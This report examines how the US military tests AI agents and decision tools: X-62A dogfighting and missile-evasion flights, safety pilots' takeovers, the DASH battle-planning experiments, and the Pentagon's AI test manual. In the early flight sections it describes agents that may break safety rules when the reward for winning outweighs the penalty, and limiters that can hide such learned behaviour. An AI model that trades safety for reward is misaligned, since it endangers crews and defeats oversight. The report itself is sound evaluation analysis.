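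A win rate doesn't measure whether an agent follows safety rules. In AlphaDogfight, the only safety rule that affected the score was the 1,000-foot floor, so an agent that passed within ten feet of its opponent would not have been penalized. Training with penalties helps, but the agent may still break a rule when the reward is large enough. For example, if an agent earns 1 point for a win and loses 0.1 for a breach, it gains on average from any breach that raises its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Testers therefore need to report breaches separately from wins.

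Flight tests also need protection that does not depend on the agent. A presentation from MIT PSAS (2024), a partnership on system safety, describes three layers of protection for learned agents on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. Engineers trained the agents to stay within limits, clipped any command outside the permitted range, and installed "envelope trips" that switched the agent off if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. On the X-62A, a safety-trip system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current.

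These layers make the flight safer but can hide what the agent has learned. If a limiter clips every dangerous command, the aircraft will show no breaches, however many such commands the agent issues. Testers should therefore record the agent's commands before clipping as well as the aircraft's movements. An agent whose commands constantly need clipping has not learned the rule and might be dangerous in an aircraft with a different limiter.

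### When safety pilots took over early

The agents' unfamiliar tactics were part of their appeal in the simulator but caused trouble in the air. Josh Wallin of CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers were reasons for test pilots to "shut off the autonomy and kill the test right from the beginning".

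This seems to conflict with the official accounts. Kohler writes that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said that they never had to take control from the AI in the flights beforehand. Perhaps Wallin and Hefron mean different flights, or Hefron does not count a pilot stopping a test out of caution as having to take control. Wallin's account is evidence that early takeovers happened, but he gives no dates or counts, so it does not show how common they were.

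Whether a safety pilot takes over depends on both the agent's manoeuvre and the pilot's expectations, so takeovers reflect the performance of the human-machine team. Suppose an agent wins 86 of 100 simulated fights (the numbers are invented). In 30 of them it uses a strange manoeuvre and wins every time, and in the other 70 it flies conventionally and wins 56. If a safety pilot stops every strange manoeuvre, the pair will win only 56 of the same 100 fights in the air, although the software is unchanged. If the testers exclude the interrupted fights, they will report 56 wins out of 70, or 80%, which omits both the agent's best tactic and the pilot's refusal to allow it.

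The safety pilot may still have been right to take over, because a manoeuvre that wins in a simulator can tear the wings off a real jet. A pilot whose life is at stake should not wait to see whether that happens. Safety pilots are also under different orders from pilots in combat, so testers cannot use their takeovers to predict how often a squadron would intervene. Testers could replay the fight in a simulator from the moment the pilot intervened and estimate whether the agent would have broken a limit. If the simulator is accurate for that manoeuvre, they could then count how many takeovers were needless, justified or too late.

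DARPA studied the pilots as well as the agents. In two-seat L-29 training jets, sensors recorded pilots' physical responses for signs of whether they trusted the AI to fight while they handled wider battle tasks. A pilot who trusts a bad agent is in more danger than one who doubts it, so more trust is not always better. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends assessing whether users' trust is "appropriately calibrated", which requires recording the agent's reliability as well as the pilot's confidence.

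Wallin's CNAS study *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that developers involve operators early and make the AI's behaviour easier to explain. That should reduce needless takeovers by pilots. But developers could also end up training the AI to avoid every tactic pilots don't recognise, including good ones.

### Sensors and uncrewed aircraft

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, X-62A testing still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. According to the paper, lessons from ACE were expected to inform DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme, which covers combat between several aircraft with incomplete information, and VENOM, an Air Force programme for testing autonomy on F-16s.

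In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed used the X-62A for Have Remy, a project on evading missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the simulated range. The best agents moved up through more detailed simulators, and at least five reached the final half-dozen flights, where they dodged simulated missiles. When one agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The participants said that the agents had successfully moved from simulation to flight, and that this was the project's purpose, rather than the number of missiles evaded. But the article gives no figures for how closely flight matched simulation.

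The HAVE HEAT project, which ended in April 2026, dealt with part of the sensor problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. The agent found its target with an infrared sensor on the X-62A and locked on without human help, which is an advance on the 2023 dogfights. However, Lockheed's count covers only completed intercepts, not how many the agent attempted, and the T-38 was flying a planned test rather than trying to hide as an enemy would.

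| Test | AI's aircraft | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Pilot in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator |
| First ACE flights, 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | Simulation |
| ACE dogfights, from 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Data feed from the opponent |
| Have Remy, 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile | Simulation |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | X-62A | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

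The Air Force is also testing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The Aviationist (2026) describes autonomous taxiing, take-off, patrol along preset waypoints and landing for these aircraft, and points to a video of operators giving such tasks to one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A. In the X-62A's dogfighting tests, the crew handled these parts of the mission.

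Autonomy software has continued to surprise operators on much simpler tasks than dogfights. Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, another of these aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he recalls that on its first live flight the autonomy software only had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and he ordered the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Search argues that surprising behaviour can also be correct, and that the Air Force still has no guidance to help operators tell whether an agent is "smart or broken". He wants simulators to map how reliable an agent is at each task. Operators could use these maps to decide when to intervene, but they would need to know how much conditions in the air differed from those in the simulator.

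The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, includes many of the methods that X-62A teams had used. It recommends surrogate platforms (testing software on a stand-in aircraft), mixed live and simulated testing, randomised simulations, and runtime assurance (monitoring a system as it operates and stepping in when it becomes unsafe). It also recommends adversarial testing and assurance cases. Its advice to developmental testers is not mandatory, and it acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet "comprehensive or mature". Testers would need such measures to interpret a pilot's early takeover from the AI.

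### Can simulation replace flight hours?

Simulation is better than flying for some purposes. Hefron said ACE's agents taught themselves through "billions" of simulated runs, more than any air force could fly. Engineers can start two agents from the same position, repeat an old test after every software change, and try a near-collision without endangering anyone. If the simulator is accurate, they can also search for rare failures that 21 flights would almost certainly miss.

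Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulator. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its simulated fights but would win 80% in the air. With 100 simulated runs, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points. With a million, it is 0.03 points, but the estimate is still 10 points too high. Twenty real flights would be too few to measure the difference reliably, because their standard error is about 9 points.

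Live flights are more useful for checking the simulator. Instruments record speed, position, load and control movements many times a second, and engineers can compare every reading with the simulator's prediction. A few well-chosen flights can therefore show whether the simulator models the aircraft accurately near the aircraft's limits, even if they are too few to estimate a win rate. An official on the Air Force Research Laboratory's project called it critical to fly the agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Engineers have to repeat some of these checks after major changes to the aircraft, its sensors or the agent.

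Sensors and opponents are harder to simulate than flight. Browne and colleagues argue that the interactions between radio waves, materials and several sensors are extremely difficult to model, and that artificial data contain only the variables people thought to include. They cite KataGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level but lost more than 97% of its games to opponents with strategies designed to exploit it. Before HAVE HEAT, they concluded that autonomous air combat was fantastical in the near term. That conclusion looks too strong for the narrow job of intercepting a cooperative aircraft, but nobody has published a comparable live test against jamming, decoys or a pilot who is free to try anything. Pilots' reactions also need live testing, because a person in a simulator does not feel the negative load or face the danger of a collision.

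Porter and colleagues propose a method, modelled on the training of junior doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The armed forces would first field the system's least risky function under supervision. During exercises and real missions, the system would also record what it would have done with more freedom, and testers would use these records to decide when to grant it. For example, an uncrewed jet could fly patrols while its software recorded when it would have attacked. Testers could then judge from real sensor data whether it chose the right moment, but not how well it would have fought, because the other pilot would never have reacted to an attack.

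## The DASH experiments: speed and quality of AI-made battle plans

Air battle managers direct aircraft that other people fly. When a target appears, they decide whether to act on it, which weapon to use, and which tankers, jammers and reconnaissance aircraft must go along. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments to see whether AI could help battle managers decide faster, and called each one a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

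Each sprint lasted two weeks. Programmers wrote new software in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, and battle managers tried it in simulated combat. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the organisers had divided the work of command into 52 decisions, and each sprint addressed one of them.

### Who took part and what they decided

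DASH 1, in April 2025, focused on the options for acting on something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), an official account, reports that four companies and a military coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The crews first fought a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software.

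In DASH 2, held in July, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The software gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems, which several of the battle managers had never been trained to use.

DASH 3, held in September, required complete courses of action. The software took a weapon already matched to a target and worked out the supporting aircraft, timing, fuel and routes. British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. The problems they were given ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

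In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three decisions in a larger event called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes seven teams whose programs passed their results to one another. Another DASH followed in July. It covered both recommended actions against targets and courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

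| Experiment | Published result on speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans; about 70% valid for one company |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for humans | 97% viable for the best machine entry, 48% for humans |
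| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figures published |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures published | No figures published |

The widely quoted 97% and 48% therefore come from DASH 3. Both figures appear on the Air Force's website, where Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the experiments, on the machine's score.

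### How much faster?

The software in DASH 2 was 16, 120 or 400 times faster than people, depending on the calculation. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. The wait for a batch of plans fell by a factor of 120. Ohlund said the software was 16 times faster but did not define the figure, which may include the time operators spent reading and choosing plans.

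The DASH 3 figures have a smaller mismatch. Ohlund said the machine's recommendations were up to 90% faster, but going from 19 minutes to less than one cuts the time by about 95%. By any of these figures, the software drafts plans far faster than people do.

A commander has to wait until somebody has checked the plan. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Generating and checking ten machine plans then takes 20 minutes and eight seconds, longer than the staff took to write three of their own. If 70% of the machine plans are sound and the officer stops at the first sound one, checking takes about three minutes on average, and the tool saves a lot of time. The time saved therefore depends on how many options the commander wants to compare and how quickly people can find the mistakes.

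### Plans that would not have worked

Claude said that the machine-generated plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. These errors are harder to spot than absurd ones, and anyone who doesn't know the sensor well may miss them.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, sounds more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude's remark is compatible with this, since people make unworkable plans too. But the higher figure is an estimate of how the repaired program would have performed on problems the programmers had already seen, so the program still needs to be tested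 on new ones.

Even at equal accuracy, software that makes many more plans also makes many more bad ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of those were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options. The software ranked its options, so a battle manager might never see most of them. The share of problems for which the first few options were sound would be a more useful measure, but the Air Force has not published it.

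### Who judged viability, and by what rule?

For DASH 3, Henley reports the share of courses of action that were "viable and tactically valid". The public accounts do not name the judges or give their criteria. Breaking Defense writes only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The accounts also do not state whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine, how many plans they assessed, or whether two judges would have agreed on the same plan.

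The rule for passing or failing a plan could matter a great deal. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to DASH 2, lists completeness among the qualities to be assessed. If a hurried crew left the tanker's call sign out of an otherwise good plan, a strict judge would fail it, while a judge who thinks like a squadron commander would pass it because someone will fill in the gap. The strict rule therefore favors software that completes every field, even if its tactics are no better. Judges who know which plans are machine-made could also favor them out of enthusiasm for the project or mark them down out of suspicion of computers.

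The simulation also did not fully model weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. If the judges had no detailed weather to check a plan against, they could hardly have caught the kind of sensor error Claude described after DASH 2.

The number of plans makes careful marking difficult. The DASH 3 invitation, in a copy held by BidNet Direct, said that the software would probably produce more courses of action than people could analyze by hand. Judges may have marked a sample, or a program may have done some of the marking. In an *SBIR* notice, a call for research by small companies, DARPA asked for simplified models that could quickly and automatically evaluate plans. Such a model would evaluate human and machine plans in the same way. However, DARPA (2025) told bidders that it would check the models' accuracy against the datasets or simulations from which they were built,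 so a model could pass and still repeat the simulator's mistakes about war.

A perfect viability score would still be only a measure of performance, because a workable plan can lose to a competent enemy. Ten viable plans might also be small variations on one route.

### The best of seven entries

The 97% is the best machine entry's score, while the 48% appears to describe the human crews as a group. Six companies and one military team entered DASH 3. The Air Force has not published the other scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical tool scored 90% or 40%.

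Picking the winner after the marks are in also inflates its score. Suppose that seven tools are equally good and each produces a viable plan 70% of the time. Judges mark 20 plans from each. By luck some tools will get 12 right and others 16 or 17, and the organisers announce the highest score. The average result over many such contests would be:

| Plans marked per tool | A tool chosen beforehand | The best of seven, chosen afterwards |
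|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | about 83% |
| 100 | 70% | about 76% |
| 1,000 | 70% | about 72% |

With 20 plans each, the winner gains 13 points without being any better than the rest. The same would happen with people. If seven crews each had a true rate of 48% and made 20 plans, the top-scoring crew would average about 63%.

This kind of luck probably does not explain all of the DASH 3 result. In the example, a tool with a true rate of 70% would have to get all 20 plans right to beat 97%, and the chance that at least one of seven such tools would do so is less than 1%. But thousands of plans may provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would. If a tool misreads a missile's range in one problem, all 300 plans it writes for that problem may fail, so the number of separate problems matters more than the number of plans.

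A buyer has good reason to look for the best of the seven tools rather than judge them by their average. It should then test the best tool on a fresh set of problems and report the score from that second test.

### Tired people and a tidy spreadsheet

Ohlund described to Breaking Defense several conditions that may help explain the human crews' score. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training and deliberately put the crews under stress, giving them an hour to solve the problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use.

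Neither the human participants nor the software's makers had seen the problems before, which was realistic because war confronts people with unfamiliar problems. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them, but as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." That is a real advantage, and it was fair for the experiment to reflect it.

However, the company whose software scored 97% had prepared the briefing for it. Its staff had put the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The score therefore reflects their work as well as the software's, and the published time of under a minute presumably excludes that preparation. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. A fairer comparison would either give the human crews a well-organised briefing too or count the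 preparation time.

The 48% figure supports only the claim that stressed crews with little training in these problems produced many flawed plans. It is weak evidence about how an experienced joint staff would perform. It also doesn't measure how well crews plan with the machine's help, because the published DASH 3 figures compare machine plans with human plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs about 80% solutions that gave her a starting point. The Air Force most needs to know whether crews turned those outputs into better plans than they would have made alone, and no published DASH 3 figure measures this.

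### The same crews, with and without the tool

DASH 1 came closer to this comparison, since its crews worked first without the software and then with it. But the order was fixed, so their improvement could have come partly from practice. MASH has the same problem. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could do five or six, but the team had also had that week to learn.

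A test of effectiveness could keep the useful part of this design and remove the advantage of going second:

1. The developers freeze the software and leave the room. In DASH 2 they often sat next to the operators, which helps them improve a program but makes it hard to tell what crews could do without them.
2. Every crew trains on the tool until using it is routine.
3. Each crew fights two scenarios of similar difficulty, one with the tool and one without. The testers draw lots to decide which condition comes first and which scenario goes with it.
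4. A live opposing force moves, hides and shoots back. Its members do not know which crews have the tool.
5. At the end of the fight, the testers score targets destroyed, friendly aircraft lost, civilians harmed and whether the crew achieved the commander's aim, by a rule they wrote down beforehand.

Testing against an opponent who reacts could strengthen or weaken the case for the software. A plan may be valid when a crew approves it and useless ten minutes later because the enemy has moved. A crew with fast software could replace the plan at once, and a one-off viability score doesn't measure that advantage. But an opponent might also notice that the software favours certain routes and wait along them.

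Each crew works both with and without the tool, so testers can subtract its score without the tool from its score with it. This removes much of the effect of differences in skill between crews. Suppose 12 crews take part, scores run from 0 to 100, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difference has a standard error of 20/√12, or about 5.8 points, and a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points. If the tool adds eight points, the result would probably not be statistically significant. Cutting the margin to about six points would take 48 crews.

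Such a test would take a lot of time and people. Twelve crews fighting twice make 24 fights, which at one a day takes nearly five working weeks. If each crew has five people and needs a day of training as well as its two days of fighting, the crews spend 180 person-days. An opposing force of ten, present for every fight, adds 240, not counting the simulator staff and judges. With 48 crews, the fights alone would take more than 19 weeks. The tools could not be updated during the test, and their makers would have better versions by the time the results came out.

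### Why the Air Force chose sprints

The organisers mostly wanted to learn what to build. The Department of Defense's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) for the series lists three purposes: exploring many approaches to AI, involving military users in development, and meeting companies that work on the problem. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that the results would help the service specify exactly what it wants to buy, instead of waiting for a vendor to guess.

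Keeping the events unclassified let six companies and allied officers take part. Certifying new software for classified networks might have taken months. Claude acknowledged that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, and said software for real use would need longer. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

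A sprint suits that purpose because it can quickly reveal that a program misreads certain messages or that the services store their data in incompatible formats, as happened in DASH 2. It cannot support the claim that AI plans better than trained staff, though many readers will interpret 97% against 48% that way.

The later events seem more useful. Henley reports that in July 2026 the laboratory's software tracked runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, and that the organisers gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Answers to such problems are harder to mark as viable or not viable, so the marking rule will matter even more.

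Some improvements would fit into two weeks at little cost. The organisers could randomise the order of the runs, copy human and machine plans into the same template before judges see them, and publish every team's score with the number of problems it is based on. On the last afternoon, they could give the winning tool a set of problems that its makers have never seen.

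## The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, and the office that oversees them

The DASH organisers could measure whatever they liked because they were exploring ideas, not approving equipment. Programmes that buy AI for troops have to follow rules. The most specific are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the operational test office issued on 9 December 2024 to apply the Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing to AI and autonomous systems. On several points the manual is stricter than the cases so far might suggest. But much of its effect depends on the test office, which lost most of its posts less than six months after issuing it.

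### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from data that people have labelled. Maven's object detector is a typical example. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The test office said it would update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

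This leaves out Lockheed's dogfighting agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning, and the language models in Maven Smart System. The manual can therefore cover only part of a product, such as the detector but not the language model that searches its detections for patterns. The general instruction still applies to both parts, so testers must test the language model too, but they have no prescribed method for it. The manual is not quite consistent, since it also includes an instruction to plan for "hallucinations", a fault of the generative systems it excludes.

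The exclusion was defensible in 2024 because the manual's method relies on datasets with right answers, such as whether a photograph shows a tank. Nobody can write down the right answers for a dogfighting agent beforehand, because its choices change what happens next. A language model can answer a question well in many different ways.

The exclusion still appears to be in force, though the evidence is incomplete. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, lists the general instruction in December 2024 and no change to it up to April 2026, but it does not list the manual separately. DOT&E, the operational test office, promises in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". No amended or replacement version of the AI manual has been found.

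### Four datasets, one of them secret

The manual divides the data for an AI system into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Developers see it | Testers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes | Yes |
| Test | Find what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge it under operational conditions | No | Yes |

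Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and test data may too. A high score on either may not carry over to new conditions, as Maven's users found in Ukraine. The independent test dataset must contain no item from the training, validation or test datasets. It must also represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, and mix familiar examples with new ones. For a vehicle detector, it might include dummy vehicles and images taken in snow or through a dirty lens.

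Testers also need access to the developers' data, because otherwise they cannot tell which examples are new to the model. The manual requires the programme manager to arrange this access, which usually has to be written into the contract.

Keeping the fourth set secret is probably the manual's most useful rule, but developers and testers could follow it exactly and still get an inflated score. Two frames taken a second apart in the same drone video count as different items, even though they look almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the model is tested on nearly the same image it was trained on. Testers would do better to split the data by whole flights, places or dates. The manual also allows an independent dataset made up entirely of artificial images, although testers must state which data are real.

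Repeated use makes a secret dataset less reliable too, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result, as with the DASH 3 entries. If testers score 20 versions of a detector, each truly 90% accurate, on the same 1,000 secret images, the best score will average about 91.8%. The manual says the independent dataset should grow over time, which helps if the testers reserve some of the new images for testing the final version.

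### The model, the system and the crew

The manual says that a test of the model on its own "may include" various checks, while a test of the model inside the full system "must include" six. It is right to put more emphasis on the full system. The required checks include how the model works with other components and with its operators, how it runs on the planned hardware, and what would follow from its errors. Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change its answers, and the manual tells testers to allow for this. It also warns that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, even if another is trained the same way.

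The manual is unusually thorough about the human-machine team. Testers must find out whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, both inside and outside its operating envelope. They must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, as Patriot crews needed to do in 2003.

The manual lists these as topics to examine but supplies few measures for them. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, although the operator's capacity is usually the more pressing question. The DOT&E annual report does include the operator's workload, fatigue and frustration among the things to measure, and says surveys are often the only way to measure them. Even if a survey shows that a crew felt overloaded, it can't show whether the crew let wrong targets through.

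Under the manual, testers also evaluate the "existence of confidence" between user and system, but a crew can be confident in a bad detector. Testers would learn more by measuring the share of correct recommendations that the crew accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. A crew that accepts every recommendation scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a crew that rejects every recommendation scores the reverse. A crew can score well on both only if its trust matches the machine's reliability.

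### Three named metrics and a blank space

The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for the model, and defines each in its glossary. Each programme must explain in its test strategy how it will derive other metrics, "tailored to unique system requirements and mission needs". The measurement gap arises here, because the manual names measures of performance but leaves each programme to invent its own measures of effectiveness.

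Some of this is unavoidable, because a vehicle detector and a radar jammer do different jobs and no single mission measure would suit both. But the manual could still have set rules for choosing a measure. It does not require a comparison with a unit that lacks the system, a pass mark fixed before the test, or a statement of how many false alarms a programme would accept to find one more target.

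Two programmes could buy the same detector and measure it differently. One might count real targets correctly engaged per mission and compare that with the count for a crew watching the video unaided. The other might count alarms processed per hour. Both metrics are tailored to a mission need, but the second can rise when the software gets worse, because more false alarms give the crew more alarms to process.

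The same bias toward data appears in the rules on how much testing is enough. The services' operational test agencies must define criteria for an adequate test, and the manual offers two examples. One measures how different the test data are from the training data. The other measures whether combinations of features that occur in the field, such as snow and low light, also occur in the test data. Both are sensible, but a tester could calculate them at a desk, and neither concerns the number of crews, missions or opposing forces.

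The Pentagon's leaders have since demanded something closer to a measure of effectiveness. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 AI strategy directed it to use metrics to assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. This makes an independent check of each programme's proposed metrics more important.

### Sixteen tests instead of 1,024

The manual recommends several techniques from software engineering, including combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between a system's inputs. It gives no worked example, so take the vehicle detector again, with five conditions at four levels each:

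- ground: sand, grass, gravel or snow
- light: noon, dusk, moonlight or dark
- weather: clear, haze, rain or fog
- camera angle: 90, 60, 40 or 20 degrees below the horizon
- concealment: none, net, dug in or smoke

Five conditions with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, far too many to fly. But many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as snow with fog. The five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, for 160 in all. Each test covers ten of these, one for each pair, so 16 tests could cover all 160 if none were repeated. The plan below does this. Each cell is one test, and its row and column give the ground and light.

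| | Noon | Dusk | Moonlight | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | Clear, 90°, none | Haze, 40°, smoke | Rain, 20°, net | Fog, 60°, dug in |
| Grass | Haze, 60°, net | Clear, 20°, dug in | Fog, 40°, none | Rain, 90°, smoke |
| Gravel | Rain, 40°, dug in | Fog, 90°, net | Clear, 60°, smoke | Haze, 20°, none |
| Snow | Fog, 20°, smoke | Rain, 60°, none | Haze, 90°, dug in | Clear, 40°, net |

Any two levels from different conditions, such as rain and smoke, occur together in exactly one cell. Covering every such pair takes at least 16 tests, because ground and light alone have 16 combinations.

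This is a very efficient way to find faults in ordinary software, where they usually appear every time their conditions occur. A learned detector may fail only some of the time under the same conditions. If it misses 20% of vehicles on gravel at dusk, it has an 80% chance of passing a single trial there, and testers would then mark that pair of conditions as passed even though the detector is unreliable in them.

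The 16 tests also cannot estimate the failure rate in any one combination, because they cover only 16 of the 1,024 combinations, once each. After a single successful trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate in one combination is below 10%, testers need 29 successes in a row. That comes to 464 trials for the 16 combinations in the table and 29,696 for all 1,024. A computer can process 30,000 stored photographs quickly, if the photographs exist. At two real flights a day, even the 464 trials would take almost eight months.

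When a test fails, the testers cannot identify the cause from the plan's results alone. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle on gravel at dusk, in fog, from 90 degrees, under a net. That test includes ten pairs of conditions that appear in no other test in the plan, and any of them might be the cause. The testers have to repeat the test and change one condition at a time. They may also miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine, because the plan covers only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three. A plan with 64 tests could cover them all.

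An operational test therefore also needs a sample drawn in proportion to the conditions the unit expects to meet. If most missions will take place in clear daylight, the average over these 16 cells is a poor guide to the average mission, because only one cell has clear weather at noon. Combinatorial tests can find the conditions in which the system breaks, and testers can then estimate how often a unit will be in those conditions and what its crew does when the software fails.

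### Watching the system after fielding

The manual requires each programme to have a plan for monitoring the system after the operational test, with criteria that trigger new tests when the design or the environment changes. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift (field inputs moving away from those in the test) promptly. They must also support automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version of the software.

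Drift is much easier to monitor than accuracy. Software can detect that this month's images are darker than last month's without identifying what any of them shows. A fall in alarms could mean either that the enemy has fewer vehicles nearby or that the detector has started to miss them. To tell which, somebody has to check the images in which the detector found nothing. In the invented drone example, with 10,000 field images and one vehicle per hundred images, the detector raised no alarm on 9,415, which contained ten missed vehicles. A spot check of 200 of those images would most likely find none of the ten. Programmes could reduce this work by planting known targets or checking against other sensors, but they would need to budget for it before fielding the system.

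### The developmental guidebook and Britain's JSP 936

The manual's companion for the earlier stage of testing is the Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which DAU dates to 27 February 2025. The guidebook offers advice, whereas programmes must follow the manual's procedures unless they obtain an exception. The two also serve different purposes. A developmental tester who finds that a detector fails on gravel should show the developer the pictures, so that the developer can fix the detector. An operational tester needs to keep some pictures back, or the final score will measure how well the developer fixed those particular failures.

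*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a public introduction from USD(R&E), the office responsible for developmental testing, describes the methods and tools as still emerging. It also describes comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI components. Measures for human-machine teams are still immature too, so it is hard to draw on developmental testing for the mission measures that the manual leaves blank.

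Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive it published in November 2024. It covers AI projects from planning to use, including testing, and makes named senior officers responsible for seeing that their organisations use AI ethically and safely. This makes it clearer than in the American system who must answer for a weak test. But Britain has no equivalent of the American law that makes full-rate production wait for an independent director's report. The American director can also reject a test plan before testing begins, if the programme is under the director's oversight.

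### Fewer people and a shorter list

The proviso matters because the Director does not oversee every programme. Under the Department of Defense manual, the Director approves exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list. Programmes off the list still have to follow the manual, but their own service is responsible for making sure they do.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian workforce. Military Times (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and that the order gave the office seven days to end its contractor support. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 posts were filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 45 authorised posts in January 2026, up from 30 but little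 more than a third of the original number.

The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five and then regained four, while the land warfare area fell from 19 to four and regained one. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been the natural place to write the promised procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning. It is unclear who will write them now.

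The oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been at least 237 in each of the previous four years. (GAO's table gives 173 as the figure for the year of the cuts, although Breaking Defense describes it as the figure before them.) As a rough measure of workload, the office had about two programmes per authorised post before the order, almost six at the low point and almost four after the partial recovery. These ratios include administrative staff but not military staff, so they are useful only for comparison with one another.

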